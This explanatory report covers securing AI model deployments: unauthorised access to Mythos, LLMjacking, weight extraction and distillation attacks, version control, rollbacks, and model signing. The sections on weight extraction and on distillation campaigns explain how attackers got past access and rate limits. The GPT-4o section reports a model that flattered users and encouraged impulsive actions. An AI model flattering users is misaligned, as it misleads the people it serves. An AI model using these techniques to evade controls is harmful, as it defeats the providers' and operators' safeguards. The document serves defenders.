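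OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to expand access through a programme called Daybreak.

These restrictions are meant to give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can find them with a similar model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from those patches, including people who will never get access to Mythos.

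Defenders outside the programme, such as a town's IT department or a volunteer who maintains a small software library, can reasonably complain that they may face the same attackers as JPMorganChase without the same tools. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies might not be able to keep up with AI-fuelled attacks. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a defender who wants to understand an exploit often has to ask the same question as an attacker. Restricting access may also hinder attackers less than it appears to. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* points out that some older models can find many of the same bugs, although more slowly.

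Giving more defenders access would answer the complaint but make leaks more likely. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could already use Mythos, and thought a leak was nearly inevitable. A restriction is easiest to justify for the first few months, while partners are still patching. After that, other developers may release comparable models while the excluded defenders still lack access.

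### The Mythos access case

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

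One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, summarising Bloomberg, states that the group used this person's credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group learned from the leak how Anthropic had named the addresses of earlier models and guessed the address for Mythos.

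The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, it chose these tasks to avoid Anthropic's attention. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access.

Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems. It didn't confirm the contractor's role, the guessed address or the access to other models. The demonstration is good evidence that the group got in, but the explanation of how they did it depends mostly on Bloomberg's source.

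If that explanation is right, the group had a working credential and the correct address, and the endpoint accepted them. The usual control is to authorize accounts for each model separately. The gateway should refuse any account that isn't on the list for Mythos, no matter how the caller found the address. An unguessable address would have slowed the group down, but addresses tend to leak through logs and documentation, so they are hard to keep secret.

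Alternatively, the contractor may have been on the list, in which case checking it wouldn't have kept the contractor's friends out. Tying the credential to one managed device would have made it harder to share, and an alert when one account was used from several locations might have exposed the group. Monitoring only for cyberattacks would have missed people who were building websites.

The Next Web blames the incident as much on vendor security as on Anthropic's control over its model. That seems fair, but Anthropic chose to let vendors provide access to a model it thought too dangerous to release. If each vendor keeps its own list of permitted users, every list has to be correct.

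### Access that somebody else pays for

The Mythos group wanted a particular model, but thieves more often want any good model they can run at someone else's expense. Researchers at the security firm Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

Google and Mandiant, its incident response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on November 2, 2026. Mandiant had responded to multiple LLMjacking cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Unauthorised charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations before they shut the attackers out.

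Google also found that some groups break into companies' clouds while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool the stolen access and resell it. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, supposedly of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

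That is just under $2 per call and roughly $125,000 per hour. At this rate, a stolen token that expired after 15 minutes would still cost the victim about $31,000. A hard spending limit of $10,000 a day would stop the calls after about five minutes, as long as the thief couldn't raise it. An alert to a human administrator may come too late. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker with a long-term access key sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026).

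Thieves don't need a key if the operator has left the endpoint open. Earlier in 2026, the security firm SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for serving downloaded models. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), Ollama requires no password on its usual port. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects apps to many models, requires authentication only if an administrator turns it on. If only one machine uses a server, Kaspersky's first recommendation is to block access from everywhere else.

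Symantec set up a honeypot that resembled an unprotected AI service to study the people who look for such servers. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire set of instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the instructions were to scan for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. By October 21, when Symantec published its findings, the honeypot had logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most requests were searches for model endpoints or exposed configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys.

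A honeypot provides good evidence that people are hunting for open endpoints, and it captures what they send. It can't be used to count attackers, since one person can use many addresses and one machine can send many requests. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that a similar decoy, run by the security firm GreyNoise, recorded two addresses probing AI endpoints tens of thousands of times. The probes used simple questions, such as how many states there are in the US, to find out which model would answer without raising an alarm.

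A honeypot can't count victims. Symantec's didn't run the attackers' tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* points out, so the study doesn't establish how well they would have worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* claims that the criminals also stole login credentials, which goes beyond what a honeypot could record. The 127,000 requests are best read as a warning that strangers will soon find an open endpoint. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attackers first try to exploit an endpoint within hours of its appearance in public scan results.

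### Copying a model through its answers

Some callers want to copy the model instead of just using it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an endpoint could give away some of the weights. At its last step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

```
scores = W × h
```

Here *h* is the internal list of *d* numbers, and *W* is a matrix of weights with one row for each token and *d* columns. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *d* is 2,000. Each answer then involves 100,000 scores, but every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same 2,000 columns. If someone collects the scores for 2,001 prompts, at least one set will be a weighted sum of the others. They can therefore find *d*, the width of the model, by counting the independent sets, and then use standard linear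 algebra to recover *W*, apart from an unknown *d* × *d* transformation.

Providers didn't report every token's score, but some APIs gave the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let callers raise the score of any token. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time until each appeared among the most likely, then calculated its original score from the result. For less than $20, they extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to stop callers from combining the two features this way. The attack did not extract the earlier layers, which contain most of a large model's weights.

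Distillation works without any scores. Copiers send a large number of prompts, save the answers and train another model to produce similar ones. They use the API like any customer, so network defences have no break-in to detect. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Google's February 2026 threat report described a rise in attempts by others to distil Gemini and called them intellectual property theft (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*). By September, Google was reporting campaigns against its models that sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts, according to Techzine.

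In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US agencies followed in September with their accusation against six China-based companies.

A provider's logs can show that thousands of linked accounts asked for similar things, such as worked solutions to programming problems. Proving distillation would also require showing that the answers ended up in a rival's training data, which the rival keeps private. A company comparing models before buying one may also send long series of systematic prompts. False names and hidden locations make that explanation less likely, but they don't show whether the answers were used for training.

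### Why limits on each account are not enough

A rate limit would be an effective defence against distillation if every copier had one account. The calculation changes quickly with more:

```
days needed = prompts / (accounts × daily limit per account)
```

| Accounts | Time to send 100 million prompts at 1,000 per account per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 274 years |
| 100 | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 10 days |

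The campaign that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily need that many, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block legitimate customers.

Opening thousands of accounts can largely be automated. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described a publicly available script that gets past the picture puzzles and text-message codes meant to keep bots out, registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Other tools pool accounts from several providers behind a single address and spread requests among them. Special browsers hide that many logins come from one computer. LB.ua reports that some underground sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans an account.

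The same trick works inside a victim's cloud. One attacker in Google's November report kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits. The victim can prevent this by setting one limit for the whole project or billing account. A provider with thousands of supposedly unrelated customers has no such shared total to limit, so it has to work out which accounts are connected.

Shared payment details, network addresses, sign-up times and near-identical prompts are useful clues that accounts are linked. Google recommends that providers analyse the network infrastructure of services that pool API access. These clues also lead providers to flag some innocent users. A university may send thousands of students' requests from one address, and a legitimate reseller pools customers by design. Requiring identity documents or a verified payment method makes each new account more expensive,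 but also turns away users who can't provide them.

Strict identity checks don't stop criminals from using stolen accounts, because those accounts have already passed them. A hijacked company account comes with a real business, a payment history and a high limit. That may be why criminals pay so much more for company accounts than for private ones, as Google analyst Jamie Collier told Infor.pl. The provider has to notice that the customer's behavior has changed, and a thief who stays close to the customer's normal volume may go undetected until someone checks the bill.

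## What counts as a new version, and how is it released or undone?

A gateway can check that an account may call a particular model, but the model's name doesn't settle what the answers will be like.

### Same weights, different answers

The system prompt is the easiest part to change. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it then ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them the instruction lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

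The best-known sampling setting is the temperature, *T*, which determines how the model's scores become probabilities:

```
probability of a token = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens
```

If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5.

Numerical precision can change which token has the highest score. The 16-bit format bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Scores of 20.07 and 20.10 both round to 20.125, so the two tokens tie, and the result may depend on how the software breaks ties. At 32 bits, the second token has the higher score. Because the model generates each token from the ones before it, one different token can change the rest of the answer.

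A stricter safety classifier can block a question that the same weights answered the day before. The choice of API may also affect behaviour. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* reports that the same models behaved substantially differently in some cases depending on which of two OpenAI APIs the researchers used, though they suspected that this happened only with fine-tuned models.

These changes don't alter the hashes of the weight files, so a version record has to cover the whole deployment configuration. A change to any part of that configuration makes a new version.

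### What a version record contains

Suppose the hospital that summarises referral letters runs a downloaded model itself. This invented record describes one release, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent for a hosted model.

| Field | Hospital runs the model | Hospital calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Release ID | `letters-42`, never reused | The same |
| Weights and tokenizer | Hash of the manifest | The provider's model ID |
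| Precision | 8-bit weights, plus the name of the conversion tool | Usually unknown |
| Serving software | Exact build, settings and chip type | API version |
| System prompt | Full text and hash | Full text of the hospital's own prompt |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2 | Any settings that the API accepts |
| Reasoning mode | Medium effort | Effort level sent with each request |
| Classifiers | Version and blocking threshold of each filter | The hospital's own filters only |
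| Tools and data | Read-only access to referral letters | The same |
| Tests | Results, date and version of the test set | The same |
| Approval | Names of the person who made the change and the reviewer | The same |
| Rollback | `letters-41`, which staff last restarted successfully on November 2 | Previous model ID and its retirement date |

The hospital needs to keep the full text of the prompt because nobody can reconstruct it from a hash. It should also note when staff last restarted the old release, since an untested backup may not work.

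Making a new version for every change can be slow. If a new jailbreak is spreading, an operator can't spend a week testing an updated classifier. It can reasonably shorten the tests, but it should still record the update as a new version. Otherwise, if somebody complains about the model's answers a month later, the emergency fix will be missing from the list of possible causes.

### Registries, snapshots and aliases

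A model registry is a database with one such record for each release, along with the location of its files and its status, such as candidate, in service or retired. Its identifiers should be immutable, so an ID always refers to the same configuration. If an engineer corrects a typo in the prompt of release 42, the result is release 43, because editing release 42 in place would leave its old test results attached to an untested configuration.

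Programs often need a name that stays the same across releases, such as `letters-production`. The registry can point this name at release 42 today and release 43 tomorrow. Providers of hosted models use aliases in a similar way. An alias is a name that the provider can move to a newer snapshot without the customer doing anything. A snapshot is a version with a fixed identifier that the provider promises not to change.

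An alias is convenient for experiments but risky in a finished product. In 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* told customers that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended specific versions for production. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the alias `chat-latest` on June 24 and October 7, 2026. A customer who tested a prompt on that alias in May could have been using a third version by mid-October.

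Aliases are a particular problem for researchers, who can't repeat an experiment on a model that has since changed. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a dated snapshot of `gpt-5-chat-latest`. The user didn't mind OpenAI keeping the built-in prompt secret, as long as the behaviour stayed fixed.

### What customers can hold fixed

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the company won't change the weights or configuration behind a model ID. Its IDs have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-opus-4-8` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. The commitment doesn't cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, and Anthropic says updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. This is a large exclusion, since routing and sampling faults caused much of the trouble with Claude in 2025.

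OpenAI has often given a model both an alias and a dated snapshot, such as `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent, but lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra`. A customer can't tell from that name whether OpenAI might later point it to a different version. OpenAI also treats changes in how models respond to prompts between snapshots as backwards compatible, so a program that switches to a newer snapshot may run without errors but produce worse answers.

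The companies also differ in how long they keep old models, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list show:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models |
| Preview models | No separate period | Possibly as little as two weeks |
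| After the final date | Requests fail | Requests through the standard API fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |

Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model may disappear from one platform before another. OpenAI's notice can be shorter than its general rule suggests. On October 14, 2026, it announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on January 14. OpenAI allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but doesn't give a reason in this case.

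Pinning a model doesn't guarantee that the API settings used with it will stay available. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related sampling controls from the API version dated October 21, 2026. Its newer models reject non-default values for these settings even on older API versions, and Anthropic advises customers to use prompts to guide the model instead.

Some OpenAI models have accepted a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in sampling. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs even when the seed and every other parameter stay the same. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* recommends watching the system fingerprint, a separate value that represents the server configuration. Customers may soon be unable to rely on seeds. A forum user reported in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI had deprecated the seed in its older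 API and left it out of the newer one.

People who use a chatbot through an app usually have even less control over which version they use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their most capable models.

### A release, step by step

Suppose the hospital wants to replace release 41 with release 42. It first freezes the new configuration as a candidate and enters it in the registry. If an engineer changes the prompt during testing, the hospital makes a new candidate and repeats any tests whose results the change might affect.

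The candidate then has to pass a release gate, a set of tests required before a version goes into service. The hospital should decide beforehand which results will block the release and who may grant an exception, because a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a poor result.

Next, the hospital sends a small share of real requests to the new version, which engineers call a canary release. A small canary can easily miss a rare fault:

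```
chance of at least one faulty answer = 1 − (1 − fault rate)^requests
```

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, 100 requests give only a 55% chance of producing at least one faulty answer. It takes 373 requests to raise the chance to 95%, and somebody still has to notice that the answer is wrong.

The hospital also compares the two versions on the same letters, which usually reduces the uncertainty in the comparison. That uncertainty can be large in small tests. If release 41 summarised 70% of 200 letters correctly and release 42 summarised 67% of a different 200 correctly, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance.

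A comparison between versions can also make a change in behaviour look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (July 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would therefore show a similar drop, even if it was no worse at identifying primes.

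Chen and his coauthors later added an equal number of non-primes, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The second figure is close to what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The June version was worse at the task as they posed it, but this doesn't show that it had lost the underlying ability. They also found that much less of its code ran directly, largely because the model had started adding formatting marks around it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. An operator can strip formatting marks with a few lines of software, but usually has to go back to the old version to recover a lost ability.

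If the comparison goes well, the hospital increases the share of requests in stages until release 42 handles all of them. It keeps release 41 ready to run. To roll back, it points the production alias at release 41 again, which restores the old prompt, classifiers and settings along with the weights.

### Why rollbacks fail

A customer can't roll back to a version that is no longer available. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A customer that switches to the replacement on November 20 can go back for only ten days. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models, but customers can no longer call those models.

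Customers can also lose other parts of a version. OpenAI is due to shut down its prompt storage and its evaluation dashboard on November 30, 2026. Anyone whose only copy of a prompt is stored with OpenAI will need to move it before then.

An old model may also be unable to use data from the new one. Claude models can produce thinking blocks, which are saved reasoning that the application sends back as the conversation continues. Earlier models can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so if a customer switches back mid-conversation, Anthropic's API drops them and the old model continues without that reasoning. It is safer to let current conversations finish on the new model, if the fault allows it, and start new ones on the old model.

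Prompts can cause similar trouble. If an engineer rewrote the prompt for the new model and saved it over the old one, restoring the old weights pairs them with a new prompt, and nobody has tested the two together. An operator also won't roll anything back if its monitoring misses the fault, as happened in several of the cases below.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

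OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before release, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The results looked good on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use.

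None of the required tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding it, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, that preference could distort the training and also make the new model look better in the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were positive.

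By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Nobody with the power to block the launch on their own judgement had explicitly decided that the model's behaviour was acceptable. OpenAI has since committed to requiring that approval. It also admitted that its release notes hadn't said enough about the changes.

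### Grok, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorized and said that somebody had bypassed its code review process for prompts. It didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. Some of Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they are not evidence of who made it.

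xAI had a review process, but its systems evidently accepted a prompt change that no reviewer had approved. The software that deploys prompts should reject any version without a recorded approval. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unapproved prompt change for an earlier incident in February.

xAI promised to prevent employees from changing prompts without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its prompts on GitHub. The published record soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic answers partly on a particular line in the prompt, and the software developer Simon Willison couldn't find that line anywhere in the published history. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into service, because xAI's manual process clearly wasn't adequate.

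### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that did not involve the model's weights. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and each kind needs its own serving software.

On August 5, Anthropic's router began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

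On August 25, a separate misconfiguration began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. Around the same time, Anthropic rewrote part of its sampling code and removed a December 2024 workaround that it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

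Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month and didn't begin deploying a fix for the routing error until September 4.

Anthropic says it had no clear way to link the complaints to its recent changes. If every answer had carried the ID of the full configuration that produced it, including the type of server, engineers could have counted complaints for each configuration. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

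### Claude Code, spring 2026

A similar problem occurred the next year in Claude Code, and Anthropic blamed three changes. The last was the length limit in the system prompt. An earlier one, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make responses faster. Anthropic explained this in the product, but users found the model less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

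On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

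In this case, Anthropic lacked a broad set of test results for the exact configuration that customers were using. It now plans to have more staff use the public build and to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the faults.

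## How do checksums and signatures verify model files?

The hospital's version record identifies its downloaded weights by a hash. If the hospital computed that hash itself after the download, it can detect only changes made to the files since then. To detect earlier changes, it needs to compare its hash with one from the publisher.

Some publishers put a checksum on the same page as the file. This catches damaged downloads, but not an attacker who replaces both the file and the checksum. The risk is realistic, since intruders got into Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, in July 2026. The hospital could look for the checksum on another site, such as the developer's own, so that an attacker would have to break into both.

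With a digital signature, the hospital needs to get the publisher's public key only once and can then check every later release. The hospital has to trust that this key really belongs to the publisher and that nobody has stolen the matching private key. Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a malicious model, and the software will correctly report that the signature is valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore has users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. If a signer's claim proves false, users can trust that signer less in future.

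The timing of the signature also matters. Google (2025) announced a signing library that lets users verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created, but if somebody alters the weights between training and signing, the signature covers the altered weights. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that public hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training, and they recommend signing during training.

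### Signing a model with three files

Google's library became the basis of OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. The format works with any kind of model file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers the weights, tokenizer, configuration and other files together.

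Suppose a publisher releases a model with three files. The signing software hashes each file and lists the results in a manifest. These hashes are invented and shortened:

```
config.json            c81d77e5...
tokenizer.json         47be0a13...
weights.safetensors    9f2c41d0...
```

The software signs the manifest and saves it in a separate file, `model.sig`, with the signature and material that helps with verification, such as the signer's certificate. The three model files don't change, so the publisher can sign a finished release without repackaging it.

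The hospital downloads all four files and tells its software which signer to expect. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the software, verification starts with the signature on the manifest. The software then hashes the model files again and compares the results with the signed list. If somebody has changed one line of `config.json`, the comparison looks like this:

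```
config.json            03aa96f2...   different
tokenizer.json         47be0a13...   same
weights.safetensors    9f2c41d0...   same
```

Verification fails even though the weights are intact. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature wouldn't match the manifest. Signing the new manifest with a different key wouldn't help either, because the hospital has configured the software to expect a specific signer's signature.

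Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing one of IBM's Granite models, deleting its configuration file and running the check again. An extra file also makes the check fail, because the new list of files contains an entry that the signed list doesn't. Detecting extra files is useful because one might be a program that the serving software would run.

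Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing them together because, as Red Hat notes, users could then mix files from different releases. For example, an old tokenizer and new weights might each have a valid signature but could produce nonsense when combined.

The check doesn't cover files that the software is set to ignore. By default, it ignores those belonging to git, the version control system in which Hugging Face stores models, because git's records can differ between copies and would cause false alarms. Suppose an engineer at the hospital also excludes a folder called `custom`, where she keeps her notes. An attacker could put a program in that folder without changing the result of the check, and the serving software would run the program if it loaded code from `custom`. The hospital should keep its list of ignored paths short and prevent the serving software from loading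 anything from those paths.

Publishers can leave a similar gap by signing only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the text files that wrap a user's message before the model processes it. People often add or edit templates after signing. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but people rarely do this with models from open hubs.

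### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets publishers choose how to prove their identity. The simplest method is an ordinary key pair. A certificate adds a statement from an authority that the public key belongs to a particular organisation. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login.

| | Key pair | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
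| What the signer has to protect | A private key | A private key | A login account or automated signing process |
| What the verifier needs | The correct public key | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | The signer's identity, the login provider's address and Sigstore's own root of trust |
| What happens if a thief gets the private key | The thief can sign until every user stops trusting the key | The authority can revoke the certificate, but users have to check for this | The certificate soon expires, so the key is of little use |

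Customers have to get the first public key or certificate from a reliable source. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the models. Someone who controlled the catalogue during a customer's first visit could supply a false certificate along with a false model. A customer who had saved the real certificate earlier, or who compared the download with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the false certificate.

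To sign a model with Sigstore, a developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that connects this identity to a temporary key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. An automated training process can have its own identity, so the signature doesn't have to depend on an employee who might leave. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. It can add entries to this log but shouldn't be able to remove them.

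The log entry's timestamp lets users confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the developer signed the model. The software automatically checks a proof that the signature is in the log. Users also have to specify the identity they expect, such as an IBM e-mail address, or they would learn only that somebody with an account had signed the model.

A thief who takes over the developer's account can still get a new certificate and sign a malicious model. The log makes the unexpected signature visible but doesn't block it, so the model will pass the check for anyone who downloads it before the company notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* is therefore somewhat optimistic in presenting the log as a way to ensure that a rogue insider can't release models in the company's name. Sigstore's documentation advises signers to monitor the log for uses of their identity.

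Sigstore's usual method relies on its public services, so key pairs and ordinary certificates suit networks without an internet connection. An organisation can also run a private copy of Sigstore, but it then has to maintain its own certificate authority and log.

An attacker who controls the storage can deliver an old version that the publisher signed. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, therefore recommends checking the model's name and, where possible, its version as well as the signer. With only a signer check, the attacker could substitute either a release with a known fault or a different model by the same company. His proposal leaves open how to ensure that a signed version is recent enough. A Sigstore signature also doesn't identify the hub that delivered the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that two hubs can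 deliver the same file with identical signatures.

### When to check, and how long it takes

OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when somebody uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it to build another model. An operator has several more opportunities:

| When the operator checks | What the check can catch |
|---|---|
| Download | A damaged file, or one that somebody replaced on the hub |
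| Registry entry | An engineer registering the wrong files |
| Deployment | Changes in the operator's storage since registration |
| Loading | Changes on the server since deployment |
| Periodic re-check | Changes on disk while the service is running |

A check on disk can't detect changes to weights already in the chips' memory. It may also miss changes made to a file just after the check. In the set-up Kliukovkin studied, the software verifies the model once, then leaves the files in a folder that other programs in the same deployment might be able to alter. If the model server restarts on its own, it uses the saved files without checking them again. Giving the server read-only access reduces the risk but doesn't stop another program from changing the files.

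KServe is a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. In a typical deployment, a helper program downloads the model at startup without verifying it. Kubernetes can check a signed container (a packaged program) before it starts, but the helper downloads the model after that check. Kliukovkin proposed having the helper verify the model, and the KServe community was still reviewing the design when he described it in July 2026.

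In Kliukovkin's design, an operator can choose whether a failed check blocks the model or only produces a warning. Blocking must also apply when the signature is missing or the checking software crashes, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature file. This lets an attacker who controls the storage prevent the service from starting, a risk he accepts. Warnings are useful while an operator is still adding signatures to old models, but they don't prevent anyone from running a fake model.

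Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an existing tool that adds signature checks to a deployment. Kliukovkin objects that the tool checks files only after they arrive and has no information about where the platform got them. For new deployments, he prefers packaging the model like a container, so that the operator can specify an exact hash before Kubernetes fetches the model.

The time hashing adds depends mainly on whether the computer has to read the file twice. Kliukovkin timed downloads on a single cloud server with 32 GB of memory. A 140 GB file, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, took 37 minutes to download. Hashing it during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing it afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, because the file was too large to fit in memory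 and the server had to read it back from disk.

At the speed of that second reading, a 1 TB model would take about 2.4 hours. A faster disk would shorten this until hashing became the bottleneck. Software can also hash parts of a file in parallel, which the OMS library supports.

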